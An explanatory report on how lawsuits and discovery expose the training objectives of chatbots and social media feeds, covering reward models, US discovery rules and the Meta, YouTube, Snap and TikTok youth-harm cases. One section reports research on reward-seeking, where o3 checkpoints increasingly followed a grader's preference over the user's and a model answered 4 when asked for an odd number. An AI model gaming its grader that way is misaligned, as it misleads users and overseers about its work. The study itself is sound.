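# What Litigation Discovery Can Reveal About How Training Objectives Are Chosen

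## Training objectives and how courts obtain company records

A training objective is the quantity that developers train a machine-learning system to increase. For a video feed it might be the minutes a user is likely to watch, and for a chatbot it is often a score that predicts which answer people would prefer. Companies rarely publish how they chose it. In the United States, however, each side in a lawsuit must give the other relevant documents, data and testimony before trial, in a stage called discovery. Suits over social media, search engines and chatbots have made some companies' internal records public. Those records can help show who decided what a product would maximise. The decision might appear in a planning document with a target in it, in a chat message between two engineers, or as a number in a configuration file that nobody discussed in writing.

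Reading such records requires some knowledge of machine learning and civil procedure. This section explains the machine learning first because it determines which documents are worth requesting.

### Training a chatbot on preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then to imitate example answers. Imitation has limits because good examples are expensive to write, and a quality such as tone has no single correct answer to copy. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers therefore collect preference data, or records of which of two or more outputs a rater or user preferred.

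Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons, in which a rater compared two models' answers to the question of who the South African president is. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions change and that it is good to check recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer. Because a record of this kind contains just a question, two answers and a choice, a reader cannot tell from it whether the rater liked the correct name, the caution or the longer reply.

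From many thousands of such choices the developer fits a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number. The usual assumption, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of two gives about 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty is 0.31 (minus the logarithm of 0.73) for a pair in which the preferred answer leads by one point, and 1.31 if it trails by one point.

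The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score does not change the result. A lawyer who found "reward: 4.2" in a company's training log would therefore learn nothing from the number alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, more generally describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measure.

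In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward signal. Developers commonly subtract from it a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its earlier version, because a chatbot trained heavily against an imperfect reward model tends to learn answers that score well only because of the model's errors. Developers also have to choose how heavily to weigh the penalty.

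Raters choose only between the answers that the company shows them, so neither they nor the public choose the training objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments made under instructions and time pressure, on which two reasonable raters may disagree, and warns that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), combining many people's comparisons does not produce a neutral "human preference", because the meaning of the resulting score depends on how the developer sampled the pairs and modelled the labels. The company also picks the raters, writes their instructions and selects the questions, and each of these decisions can leave a written record.

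### Rewards from principles, AI judges and automatic checks

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, and an AI evaluator then replaces the human rater in picking the better of two answers. Anthropic has since replaced the list with a long document, *Claude's Constitution*. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic adds that its model Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The published document does not include those rankings or state how much weight they carry in training.

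For mathematics and computer code, a program can often check an answer by comparing it with a known solution or running tests. As Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, the developer must still decide what to reward and by how much, since it may also want to reward style, consistency or a particular length.

When no program can check an answer, many developers use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. For example, an invented rubric for a medical question might give plus 5 for advising urgent care, plus 3 for explaining why in plain words, and minus 4 for making up a dosage. An answer that advises urgent care and makes up a dosage, without the explanation, earns (5 − 4) / 8,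 or 0.125. If the last weight were minus 1, the same answer would earn 0.5. A rubric is unusually good evidence of intent because it gives each quality a numerical weight.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the AI judge meaningfully changes the trained model even when the rubric stays the same. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, one small model scored 0.37 on a set of health questions after training with one judge and 0.46 after training with another, although the first judge had agreed more closely with the reference judges. A third, inexpensive judge produced 0.45. A company could reasonably pick its judge on price, in which case the decision would appear in a budget discussion rather than a policy document.

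Commercial chatbots are trained on a combination of these signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published behaviour rules and liked by users. According to the company, the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's final behaviour. A request for "the objective" of such a system would miss much of the relevant material if it did not cover how the company chose that weighting.

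### Goal, metric, objective and behaviour

A company's goal, the metric it uses as a proxy for that goal, the training objective its engineers specify, and what the model learns are separate facts, and each needs its own proof.

The goal is what management wants, such as revenue or a product that people find useful. A proxy metric, such as Instagram's figures for time spent, is a number that stands in for something harder to measure. The specified training objective is whatever the training code increases. Researchers sometimes call this objective a proxy too, because it also stands in for something else. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term this way for rubric scores. Within a company, however, the two are distinct, because a dashboard can display a proxy metric for years without any engineer putting it into a reward.

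A metric can shape a model without being part of the training code. Before a release, OpenAI tries a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If the company makes several candidates and ships the one with the best numbers, it has selected for those numbers even if none of them was a reward signal. So an email in which an executive celebrates longer sessions shows that the executive cared about session length, but not that session length was in the training objective. Even if it wasn't, it could still have influenced which model was released. Metrics do sometimes become part of the training objective, as when OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward in the April 2025 ChatGPT update.

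The model may learn something different again. Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking as a gap between the learned reward and the true usefulness of an answer. A reward model may predict raters' choices well on average and still fail during training, because training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model overrates, including kinds that were rare or absent in the preference data. Typical results are wordy or repetitive replies that score well but that people dislike.

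A model can also learn a rule that nobody specified. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right. For their own experiment, they took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several points in a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, telling one copy that the grader rewarded a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user, preferred the opposite, and telling the other copy the reverse. They measured how far each pair's code followed the grader, and found that this tendency grew as training went on. In a separate example, a late version of a model was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray block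 of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and returned 4.

A model can behave harmfully even when its training objective was well meant, so a court cannot treat the harm as proof that anyone asked for it, or the objective as proof that there was no harm. Test results from the time that show what the company knew about the model it had produced may matter more than the formula for the objective.

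### From a complaint to a document request

Civil cases in the federal trial courts follow a single set of rules, which took effect in 1938 and was last amended in 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. State courts, which hear many suits against technology companies, have their own, broadly similar rules. Federal Rules 26 to 37 cover discovery, and Elias, Muller and colleagues (2026) reprint them in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*.

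A company must preserve relevant material once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, even if nobody has requested it yet. Judges developed that duty, and Rule 37(e) sets the consequences when a party fails to take reasonable steps and electronic records are lost beyond recovery or replacement. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order only the measures needed to cure the harm. Harsher measures require a finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records. The judge may then presume that the records were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or end the case against the party. A company that routinely overwrites its old reward settings, with no lawsuit in prospect, does not violate this rule, even if the settings would have been useful later.

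The plaintiff must also file an adequate complaint before getting discovery. *Discovery Dark Matter*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, recounts how the Supreme Court changed the standard for complaints in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* out of concern about the cost of discovery. A complaint now has to contain facts that make the claim plausible. This is hard when the facts are in the defendant's files, which is one reason leaks and former employees matter so much at the start of these cases.

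Both sides then meet to plan discovery under Rule 26(f). Rule 26(a)(1) requires each to disclose, without being asked, only material it may use to support its own case. The company need not volunteer a memo that hurts its case, so the plaintiff has to request such documents. Under Rule 34, a party may ask to inspect, copy, test or sample documents and stored data, and the company has 30 days to respond. The request must describe the material "with reasonable particularity", which is difficult for outsiders because they seldom know what a ranking change or a reward signal was called internally. Rule 33 helps a little by letting each side put up to 25 written questions to the other, which must answer them under oath. The plaintiff can use one to ask who approved a given launch.

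Under Rule 26(b)(1), the material a plaintiff requests must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. A demand for every comparison raters ever made would probably fail. A request for the raters' instructions for one release would have a better chance, because it is much smaller and only the company has the instructions.

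Privileged material is outside the scope of discovery. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, so a company may withhold an engineer's email asking its lawyer whether a metric creates liability. But it cannot withhold the metric itself just because it sent the lawyer a copy. Rule 26(b)(5) requires a party that withholds a document as privileged to say so and describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim.

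Discovery disputes usually end in the trial court. *Discovery Dark Matter* reports that in many districts a magistrate judge (a judicial officer who assists the district judge) decides them first, and the district judge can review the decision. Appeals are rare, and an appeals court reverses only if the trial court abused its discretion. Whether a plaintiff sees a company's reward weights can therefore depend on how one or two judges balance the burden of producing them against the benefit.

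### Production, testimony and expert reports

Companies seldom hand over sensitive records without a protective order, a court order that limits who may see material produced in discovery. Rule 26(c) allows one for good cause and expressly covers trade secrets and confidential research. In large cases the parties commonly agree at the start on a single order, under which each side marks its own documents as confidential and only lawyers, experts and a few others may read them. *Discovery Dark Matter* describes a case in which Coca-Cola settled rather than obey a court order to disclose its formula, even under robust confidentiality protections. A developer that valued its training recipe as highly could also settle to avoid producing the record.

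If a company gives evasive answers, Rule 37(a) lets the other side ask for an order compelling better ones. If the company disobeys that order, the judge may treat the disputed facts as established or enter judgment against the company under Rule 37(b).

Documents often show that something changed but not why. Lawyers can ask for the reason in a deposition, which is sworn questioning before trial under Rule 30. Each side may take up to ten depositions of up to seven hours each, unless the parties agree or the court orders otherwise. If an individual engineer doesn't remember who raised a weight from 0.1 to 0.3, a party can question the company itself under Rule 30(b)(6). The party lists the topics, and the company must provide someone to testify to what it knows or can reasonably find out.

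Under Rule 26(a)(2), a retained expert must submit a written report that gives every opinion, the reasons for it, the facts or data considered, and the expert's fee. An expert might explain what a reward function does, or estimate how a change in it affected users. Such a report can be the clearest account of a system that outsiders ever get, but it is an interpretation by someone paid by one side, and it deserves less weight than the code or email it relies on.

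### Why most produced documents never become public

Documents produced in discovery go to the opposing lawyers, not to the court or the public. Rule 5(d)(1)(A) forbids the parties to file most discovery material until they use it in the case or the court orders them to file it (reprinted in Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2026, *Title II. Commencing an Action; Service of Process, Pleadings, Motions, and Orders*). A big case can involve millions of pages, of which the lawyers use a few thousand. A protective order covers most of the rest. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court held that such an order can stop a newspaper that is a party to the case from publishing what it learned through discovery.

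A document usually enters the court file as an exhibit to a motion, often one for summary judgment under Rule 56, which asks the judge to decide a claim without a trial. If the document is confidential, the judge may allow the party to file it under seal. Rule 5.2(d) lets the court later make the filing public or order a redacted version, and the redactions may well include the weights.

The public sees only a selection of the company's records. The plaintiff's lawyers attach the most damaging pages they have, and the company responds with pages that put those in a better light. An unsealed email is good evidence that someone wrote those words on that date, but poor evidence of how typical they were. A quotation in a complaint is even weaker evidence, because the plaintiff chose where it starts and stops and the rest of the document may remain sealed.

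A trial makes more of the record public. The parties list their exhibits at least 30 days beforehand under Rule 26(a)(3), and witnesses testify in open court. But according to *Discovery Dark Matter*, ninety percent or more of civil cases settle, and sealed exhibits can stay sealed after a settlement. Mass litigation makes it somewhat more likely that records will become public. When many similar federal suits are pending, a judicial panel can send them to one judge for the stages before trial, which is called multidistrict litigation. A rule specific to this procedure, Rule 16.1, took effect in December 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Amendments to Federal Rules Effective December 1, 2025* (2025). Lawyers can then use the same documents and depositions across all the suits. They often begin with a bellwether trial, an early trial of one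 case that tests the evidence and the likely value of the other cases. That trial may be the first time jurors or reporters see the internal records.

### Investigative subpoenas

Governments can obtain company records more directly through an investigative subpoena, a demand for records that an agency or a state attorney general can serve before any lawsuit exists. Zambrano (2020), in *Discovery as Regulation*, argues that where Congress relies on private plaintiffs to enforce a statute, their discovery is best understood as an extension of the subpoena power of agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. On this view, the prospect of disclosure also changes how companies behave.

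Unlike a plaintiff, an agency investigator has no complaint to defend. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court accepted that an agency may investigate merely to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. An agency can therefore ask how a company chose its reward signals before anyone can plausibly plead that the choice caused harm. If the company refuses, the agency generally has to ask a court to enforce the demand, and the company may ask a court to quash it. The records go to the investigators, often under confidentiality rules, and there may be no court file that a journalist could ask a judge to unseal. Unless the agency sues, publishes its findings or announces a settlement, the public may learn little beyond the subpoena's existence.

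## Meta's goals for time spent on Instagram and Facebook

Since 2022, thousands of families and school districts have sued the owners of Instagram, Facebook, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok over alleged harm to young users. Twenty-nine states brought a joint case in 2023 against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The plaintiffs all allege that the companies built their apps to make children use them compulsively, so their lawyers asked for records of what the companies had been trying to increase. Some of the records they obtained contain explicit targets.

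Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court oversees the California cases. In Oakland, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees the federal ones, including the states' case. New Mexico sued Meta separately. The cases share evidence. For example, jurors in New Mexico watched a recorded deposition in which Previn Warren, who also represents plaintiffs in the federal litigation, questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

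### How the records reached open court

The companies asked Kuhl to decide the first test cases without a trial, which gave the plaintiffs a reason to show her documents. At a hearing on 28 October 2025, the plaintiffs' lawyers displayed internal records from all four companies. Kuhl allowed this over the companies' repeated objections and before ruling on their request to keep the records sealed, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025).

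Much more followed in November, when the plaintiffs in Los Angeles filed 5,807 pages built around the reports of four experts. A week later, the school districts suing in federal court filed a 235-page brief, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), which quotes hundreds of exhibits. Partly unsealed versions of some exhibits appeared on the federal docket in January and March 2026. In June, Gonzalez Rogers refused to seal any material cited in her ruling merely because a party called it confidential or proprietary. That ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), calls many of the sealing requests overbroad.

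### Targets and forecasts

Zuckerberg testified before a Los Angeles jury on 18 February 2026, in the first bellwether trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley or K.G.M., said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing the time users spent by 12% in 2016. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* credits the figure to the *Wall Street Journal*. The email is especially clear evidence of a corporate goal because it gives a number and a deadline, and Zuckerberg ran the company when he wrote it.

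At their own trial in Oakland in August 2026, the states used a 2016 email that described Instagram's overall company goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*, which does not name the email's author. The school districts' brief quotes the words "Mark is suggesting that teen time spent be our top goal in 2017" from the deposition of Adam Mosseri, now the head of Instagram. In another 2016 email, Zuckerberg is described as having decided that teenagers would be the company's top priority for the first half of 2017. That email is listed in *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026), a list of exhibits compiled by The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group. The words quoted from the deposition report only a suggestion, and the decision as quoted concerns teenagers in general, not their time. Together,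 the records leave little doubt that managers were discussing teenagers' time as a target for 2017.

Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, an NPR report, quotes a 2018 document that Lanier showed the jury: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Instagram's minimum age is 13, and Lanier presented the line as proof that the company was undercutting its own rule. The line is about recruiting young users, not how long they should stay in the app. Lanier also showed documents with goals for the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, and Zuckerberg replied that he did not remember the context of an email more than ten years old.

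Press accounts of exhibits are not always reliable on details. NPR's February report describes a 2020 document in which 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. Michigan Public's report on the verdict, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), describes the finding as a comparison between Instagram and competing apps.

The most recent numbers come from a 2022 document that set out "milestones" for Instagram. According to *Takeaways*, by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle for CNN, the document projected that average daily use would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. That is a 15% increase over three years, or a little under 5% a year, much slower than the 12% Zuckerberg wanted for 2016 alone. *Takeaways* also describes a document in which Mosseri wrote that Reels, Instagram's short-video feature, had "driven time to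 all-time highs". Mosseri's personal "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent.

### Meta's answer

In the deposition shown in New Mexico, Zuckerberg agreed that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" and said that the company had focused on other metrics since some time in 2017. Lee (2026), in *'That's not what we're trying to do'*, an Associated Press report, adds that he conceded having set employees goals for the time teenagers spent. This sworn testimony from the person who set the goals is better evidence for the years before 2017 than any email could be.

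For the later period, Zuckerberg made two arguments in Los Angeles. He said first that milestones are not goals: "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see." He also argued that time spent is a proxy. He told the jury that people use valuable things more, so time spent helps show whether Instagram is useful and how it compares with rivals, but that using it this way is different from asking a team to push people to spend more time. The Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) gives the fullest account of this exchange. Lanier asked whether doing something more could also be a sign of addiction. Zuckerberg said that it could, but that he did not think it applied here.

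Meta also disputes the motive. A company witness named Lyons told the court in Oakland that it was a "misconception" that more time on Instagram means more advertising money, because ads become less valuable the longer a person stays (MLex, 2026). The District Court, citing the deposition of Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said the company needs to maintain or increase users and engagement to keep its revenue. Both statements can be true if later minutes earn less than earlier ones but still earn something.

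### Time spent after 2017

The 2022 document alone does not show whether its figures were forecasts or goals. A finance department has to predict usage to plan its servers and revenue, and a table of predicted minutes would look much the same whether or not anyone's bonus depended on it. Records of what happened when Instagram missed a milestone would help show which they were, as would the performance reviews of the teams involved. Joshua Simons, a former Facebook research scientist, testified that bonuses went to teams that significantly boosted engagement, including time spent, but the brief gives no dates for that practice.

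Mosseri's stretch goal is harder for Meta to explain. Instagram launched Reels in 2020, so Mosseri must have written about its success at least two years after the company says it had moved on from time-spent goals. Zuckerberg told Congress that he did not give the Instagram team "goals around increasing the amount of time that people spend". That may be literally accurate, since the goal in this document was Mosseri's own, but Mosseri was the head of the product.

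A metric can also affect product decisions without being a target. Product teams often have metrics, usually called guardrail metrics, that a new feature must not damage. A team whose guardrail is time spent is not told to raise it, but cannot launch a change that lowers it by much. This happened with two Instagram features after 2017.

"Project Daisy" would have hidden the number of likes on posts. In tests, Meta's researchers found that it led people, including teenagers, to compare their likes with other people's less often. Meta shelved the idea after the tests, which ran in early 2020, and offered hidden likes as an optional setting in 2021. The plaintiffs' brief quotes a document estimating that the project reduced advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%, which is about seven seconds a day for someone who uses Instagram for 40 minutes. An internal message called the results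 "pretty negative to FB metrics". Some evidence supports another explanation for the decision. Zuckerberg wrote that he was not convinced a full rollout would be positive, and another document suggests that he wanted stronger evidence. The documents show that Meta measured the lost time and that employees considered it a drawback, but they don't show how much it influenced the decision.

The record for "Take a Break", a reminder to stop after 20 minutes, is more explicit. Under a 2021 planning document, the team was to disregard versions "with material ecosystem regressions", meaning noticeable losses in Meta's business metrics. Meta launched the version that users had to find and switch on themselves. It had projected that more than 99% of teenagers would never use it, and an analysis had predicted no effect on measures that included "IG Time Spent". At the Oakland trial, Volichenko, a former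 employee who worked on the feature, recalled arguing that the reminder should be on by default for younger teenagers. Volichenko testified that the team did not get approval because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Fortune, 2026). This testimony is consistent with the planning document, and the two together are stronger evidence than either would be alone.

The exhibits partly support Zuckerberg's account. The later ones do not include a companywide order like the one for 2016, but Instagram's head still wanted to increase time spent, and safety features could not reduce it by much.

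### The scores that replaced it

Zuckerberg described the replacement as "utility and value", but Meta needed something it could count. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", and its engineers turned the phrase into a points system. In the version the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a substantial comment was worth 30, before adjustments for how closely the people were connected. With these weights, an invented post with 100 likes would score 100, while one with 10 likes, 6 angry reactions and 3 substantial comments would score 130 (10 + 30 + 90), even if all three comments were insults.

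Those weights come from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied and gave to the newspaper and to Congress, not from discovery. The only evidence of the same system in the plaintiffs' brief is an internal document in which an employee objects that Facebook counted an angry reaction as four times as important as a like. The employee adds that Zuckerberg had called anger a reasonable way to show dislike of a post. Facebook lowered the weight of the angry reaction more than once, so this figure of four and the earlier figure of five may come from different dates.

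Discovery did produce a description of how Meta's ranking works in general. For each post the system predicts several things the user might do, such as resharing it or watching more than 95% of it. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results in what Meta calls its "value model":

score = w₁ × P(reshare) + w₂ × P(watch over 95%) + …

The post with the highest score appears first, and the system repeats the calculation for the next slot. A separate model predicts each action, and each model has a training objective in the sense of the previous section. People at Meta also choose the weights, which determine what the feed as a whole favours.

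Under this formula, a company can drop time spent as a team goal and still have a feed optimized for it. If the weight on finishing a video is large, the system will rank videos that hold people's attention higher, whatever the team's official target is. Several employees described ranking in those terms. One wrote that it was "primarily driven by p(eyeballtime) and p(engagement)", where p stands for predicted probability. Another wrote that the algorithm was "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement", for teenagers as much as for adults, and that this made the claims in "the lawsuits" hard to refute. The reference to lawsuits suggests that the message was written in 2022 or later. Meta's algorithm expert, Larry Birnbaum, whom the company later withdrew, did not dispute under questioning that the ranking systems employ "user engagement objectives". Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that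 he disagreed with the description of an algorithm designed simply to maximize engagement.

A chat message is weak evidence of what code does, because engineers exaggerate and may know only their own part of the system. Birnbaum's answer is stronger evidence because Meta had hired Birnbaum as a witness to study the code, and the answer went against the company's interest. But "employs engagement objectives" doesn't rule out other objectives. To judge whether the systems have any, a court would need to compare the weights on clicks, watching and comments with those on any measure of whether people were glad they had watched. One employee complained that metrics based on surveys were at a disadvantage to behavioural ones "like sessions", the number of times people open the app.

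### From scattered messages to an account of design

The 5,807-page filing in Los Angeles is mostly the work of four experts who reviewed internal documents, research and messages between engineers and executives. *'We're basically pushers'* (Katzenberger, 2025) reports that the experts broadly concluded that the companies knew their products were addictive and still put engagement ahead of safety. Many of the records they relied on stayed sealed, and most of those in the filing are extracts from longer conversations, so readers often have only an expert's statement about a document.

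Such work is useful because it connects different kinds of records. On ranking, the federal brief combines a technical list of the signals and predictions in Meta's system, an expert's explanation of how the system adds them up, and testimony from experts on both sides that the programs that recommend posts are separate from those that remove bad ones. With these records, another expert could check an engineer's remark about "optimizing teens feeds for engagement" against the identifiable part of the code it refers to.

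The same method can also lead to conclusions that a document doesn't support. The brief notes that the source code of Meta's ranking algorithm includes variables called "Had eating disorder" and "Had weight change", and that Birnbaum could not rule out their use in targeting advertisements. A variable's name does not show that anyone filled it with data, or that it affected what users saw. The plaintiffs also cite documentation that let a ranking change worsen a safety measure by 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for users in general. Birnbaum agreed it was "intuitively plausible" that this protected teenagers less than it should. Meta's engineers may also have allowed a wider margin for teenagers because measurements of a smaller group are noisier. The numbers are solid evidence of a rule, but whoever wrote the rule would have to explain the reason for it.

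Some quotations read differently in context. The brief quotes a chat between two researchers as "IG is a drug…We're basically pushers", without marking where one stops and the other begins. According to Katzenberger, a second employee wrote the second half, which began "LOL, I mean, all social media". The first researcher, Shayli Jimenez, testified that the comments were sarcastic. Meta said the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". TikTok objected to one of the four reports, in which Drew Cingel, a communications professor, quoted a company document comparing its American app to opium. TikTok said the document had only mentioned other people making that claim, which it called false.

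Before the trial, Kuhl ruled that ten of the eleven doctors and researchers proposed as experts could testify, but not about the companies' intentions. Jurors had to rely on the emails and the executives' own testimony to work out what the executives wanted.

### YouTube and Snap

The same cases produced records from Google and Snap, though the public ones contain less about numerical targets. In a February 2023 email chain, YouTube managers discussed "teen-specific fun, engagement, and responsibility OKRs". OKRs (objectives and key results) are formal goals that many technology companies set for their teams. YouTube therefore had engagement and responsibility goals for teenagers, but the published extract does not include the measure for either. A 2018 slide deck concluded that limiting autoplay at night could help users sleep more. Three years later, someone commented on another deck: "How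 are we measuring wellbeing? Current answer – we're not?" These quotations were selected by The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the companies. Google told Katzenberger that the suits "fundamentally misunderstand" how YouTube works and that the allegations were untrue.

The Snap record that drew the most attention concerns "Snapstreaks", a counter of how many days in a row two friends have exchanged photos or videos. In January 2017 an employee, whose name the court filing redacts, wrote that the company seemed "to have tapped into some mass psychosis" in which 17 million people had to keep their streaks going, and was glad that a coming change would make streaks more fun. The email shows that someone at Snap had noticed the compulsion and was pleased about it, but not that Snap had set out to create it or that the writer had any say in the design.

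### Evidence about harm

The plaintiffs relied on Meta's internal research, much of it surveys, to show how the company's goals affected people. In 2018 Meta matched a survey of 20,000 American Facebook users with data on their behaviour and classed 3.1% as having severe "problematic use" and 55% as having a mild form. A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries, with revised questions, put problematic use at 12.5%. Meta's definition required people to report, very often or all the time, both damage to something such as sleep or relationships and either a lack of control over their use or guilt about it. Zuckerberg answered "Yes" in his deposition when asked whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

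Such surveys are good evidence of what Meta knew but much weaker evidence that its apps caused harm, since people who already sleep badly or feel low may also use their phones more. Both sides in Oakland quoted the same survey. The states cited the one in five teenagers who felt worse after using the apps, and Meta cited the 41% who felt positively. Experiments are better evidence of cause, which makes the Project Daisy tests valuable, although they measured comparison over likes rather than depression or eating disorders. Meta also ran a pilot, which it later halted, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety.

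None of these studies isolates the effect of the ranking objective. To do that, Meta would have had to give some teenagers a feed with different ranking weights and track their health as well as their clicks. An employee did write that "optimizing for sessions just naturally distributes more harm to teenagers", apparently meaning harmful posts. Meta could check that claim against its logs of what appeared in the feed, but this would not establish whether the posts made anyone ill.

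In June 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers found enough evidence for a trial on whether Meta had designed its platforms to be addictive, citing employees' own descriptions of compulsive use. Her order also listed the "existence, qualities, and/or scope of social media addiction" as a matter in dispute. At that stage a judge must read the evidence in favour of the side resisting the motion, so the order means that a reasonable jury could agree with the states, not that the states were right. At trial, Zuckerberg maintained that existing research had not shown that social media worsens young people's mental health.

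### Two verdicts and a settlement

The Los Angeles jury decided for Kaley on 25 March 2026. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, making their shares of the total $4.2 million and $1.8 million. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that two of the twelve jurors consistently disagreed. Kaley's lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not that the apps were the main cause. The judge had told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw, because federal law shields companies from liability for what users post.

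The jury also found that both companies knew the design or operation of their platforms was dangerous or likely to be dangerous when used by a minor, and that they failed to warn adequately of the danger. It had to consider notifications, autoplay and endless feeds as well as ranking, so the verdict does not single out a time target or a set of weights as the cause. Meta responded that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Google said it would appeal.

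A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of young users, in a case largely about child predators. A second phase, in which a judge would decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, was due to start in May. By August, The Next Web put the total at $942 million, which implies the nuisance phase added about $567 million.

The states' trial opened in Oakland on 18 August with an advisory jury, which left the final decision to Gonzalez Rogers. On 26 August, before Zuckerberg had testified, Meta and a coalition of 51 attorneys general announced a settlement, subject to court approval. Meta would pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if rivals adopted comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Ortutay and Chan (2026) explain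 in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that the extra money also depends on YouTube and TikTok together paying as much as Meta. Meta's own total of $18 billion apparently includes a large award for Texas. Meta denied all wrongdoing, Scientific American reported, and the largest payment in these cases came without any finding about the company's goals or their effects. The suits by individuals and school districts continued.

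*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) lists the changes Meta agreed to make, which an independent auditor would oversee. Users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either. Meta would also have to hide like counts from these users, which is close to what it declined to do by default after the 2020 tests. The list includes no rule about what the ranking system may maximise, although users under 18 could choose a feed that is not personalised.

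## TikTok's ranking formula and habit figures

TikTok settled before the Los Angeles trial, so the jury decided nothing about the company's goals. Much of what outsiders know about those goals comes from two disclosures that no court intended. An employee leaked a description of the ranking system to a newspaper in 2021, and Kentucky's attorney general failed to redact a complaint properly in 2024.

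### Kentucky's faulty redactions

Fourteen attorneys general investigated TikTok for more than two years, and states sued it on 8 October 2024. They had received its internal records under confidentiality agreements, so they blacked out dozens of passages in their complaints. In Kentucky's version, the black boxes hid the words without deleting them. Reporter Sylvia Goodman told Louisville Public Media (2024) that pasting the text into a new document made it readable. *States probed TikTok for years*, an NPR report (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024), described about 30 pages of recovered material.

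A judge sealed the whole complaint at the attorney general's request the day after Kentucky filed it, but this was too late to contain the leak. MediaPost's *Kentucky AG Leaks TikTok Data About Metrics, Teen Addiction* noted that a local news site still had the complaint online the following Monday.

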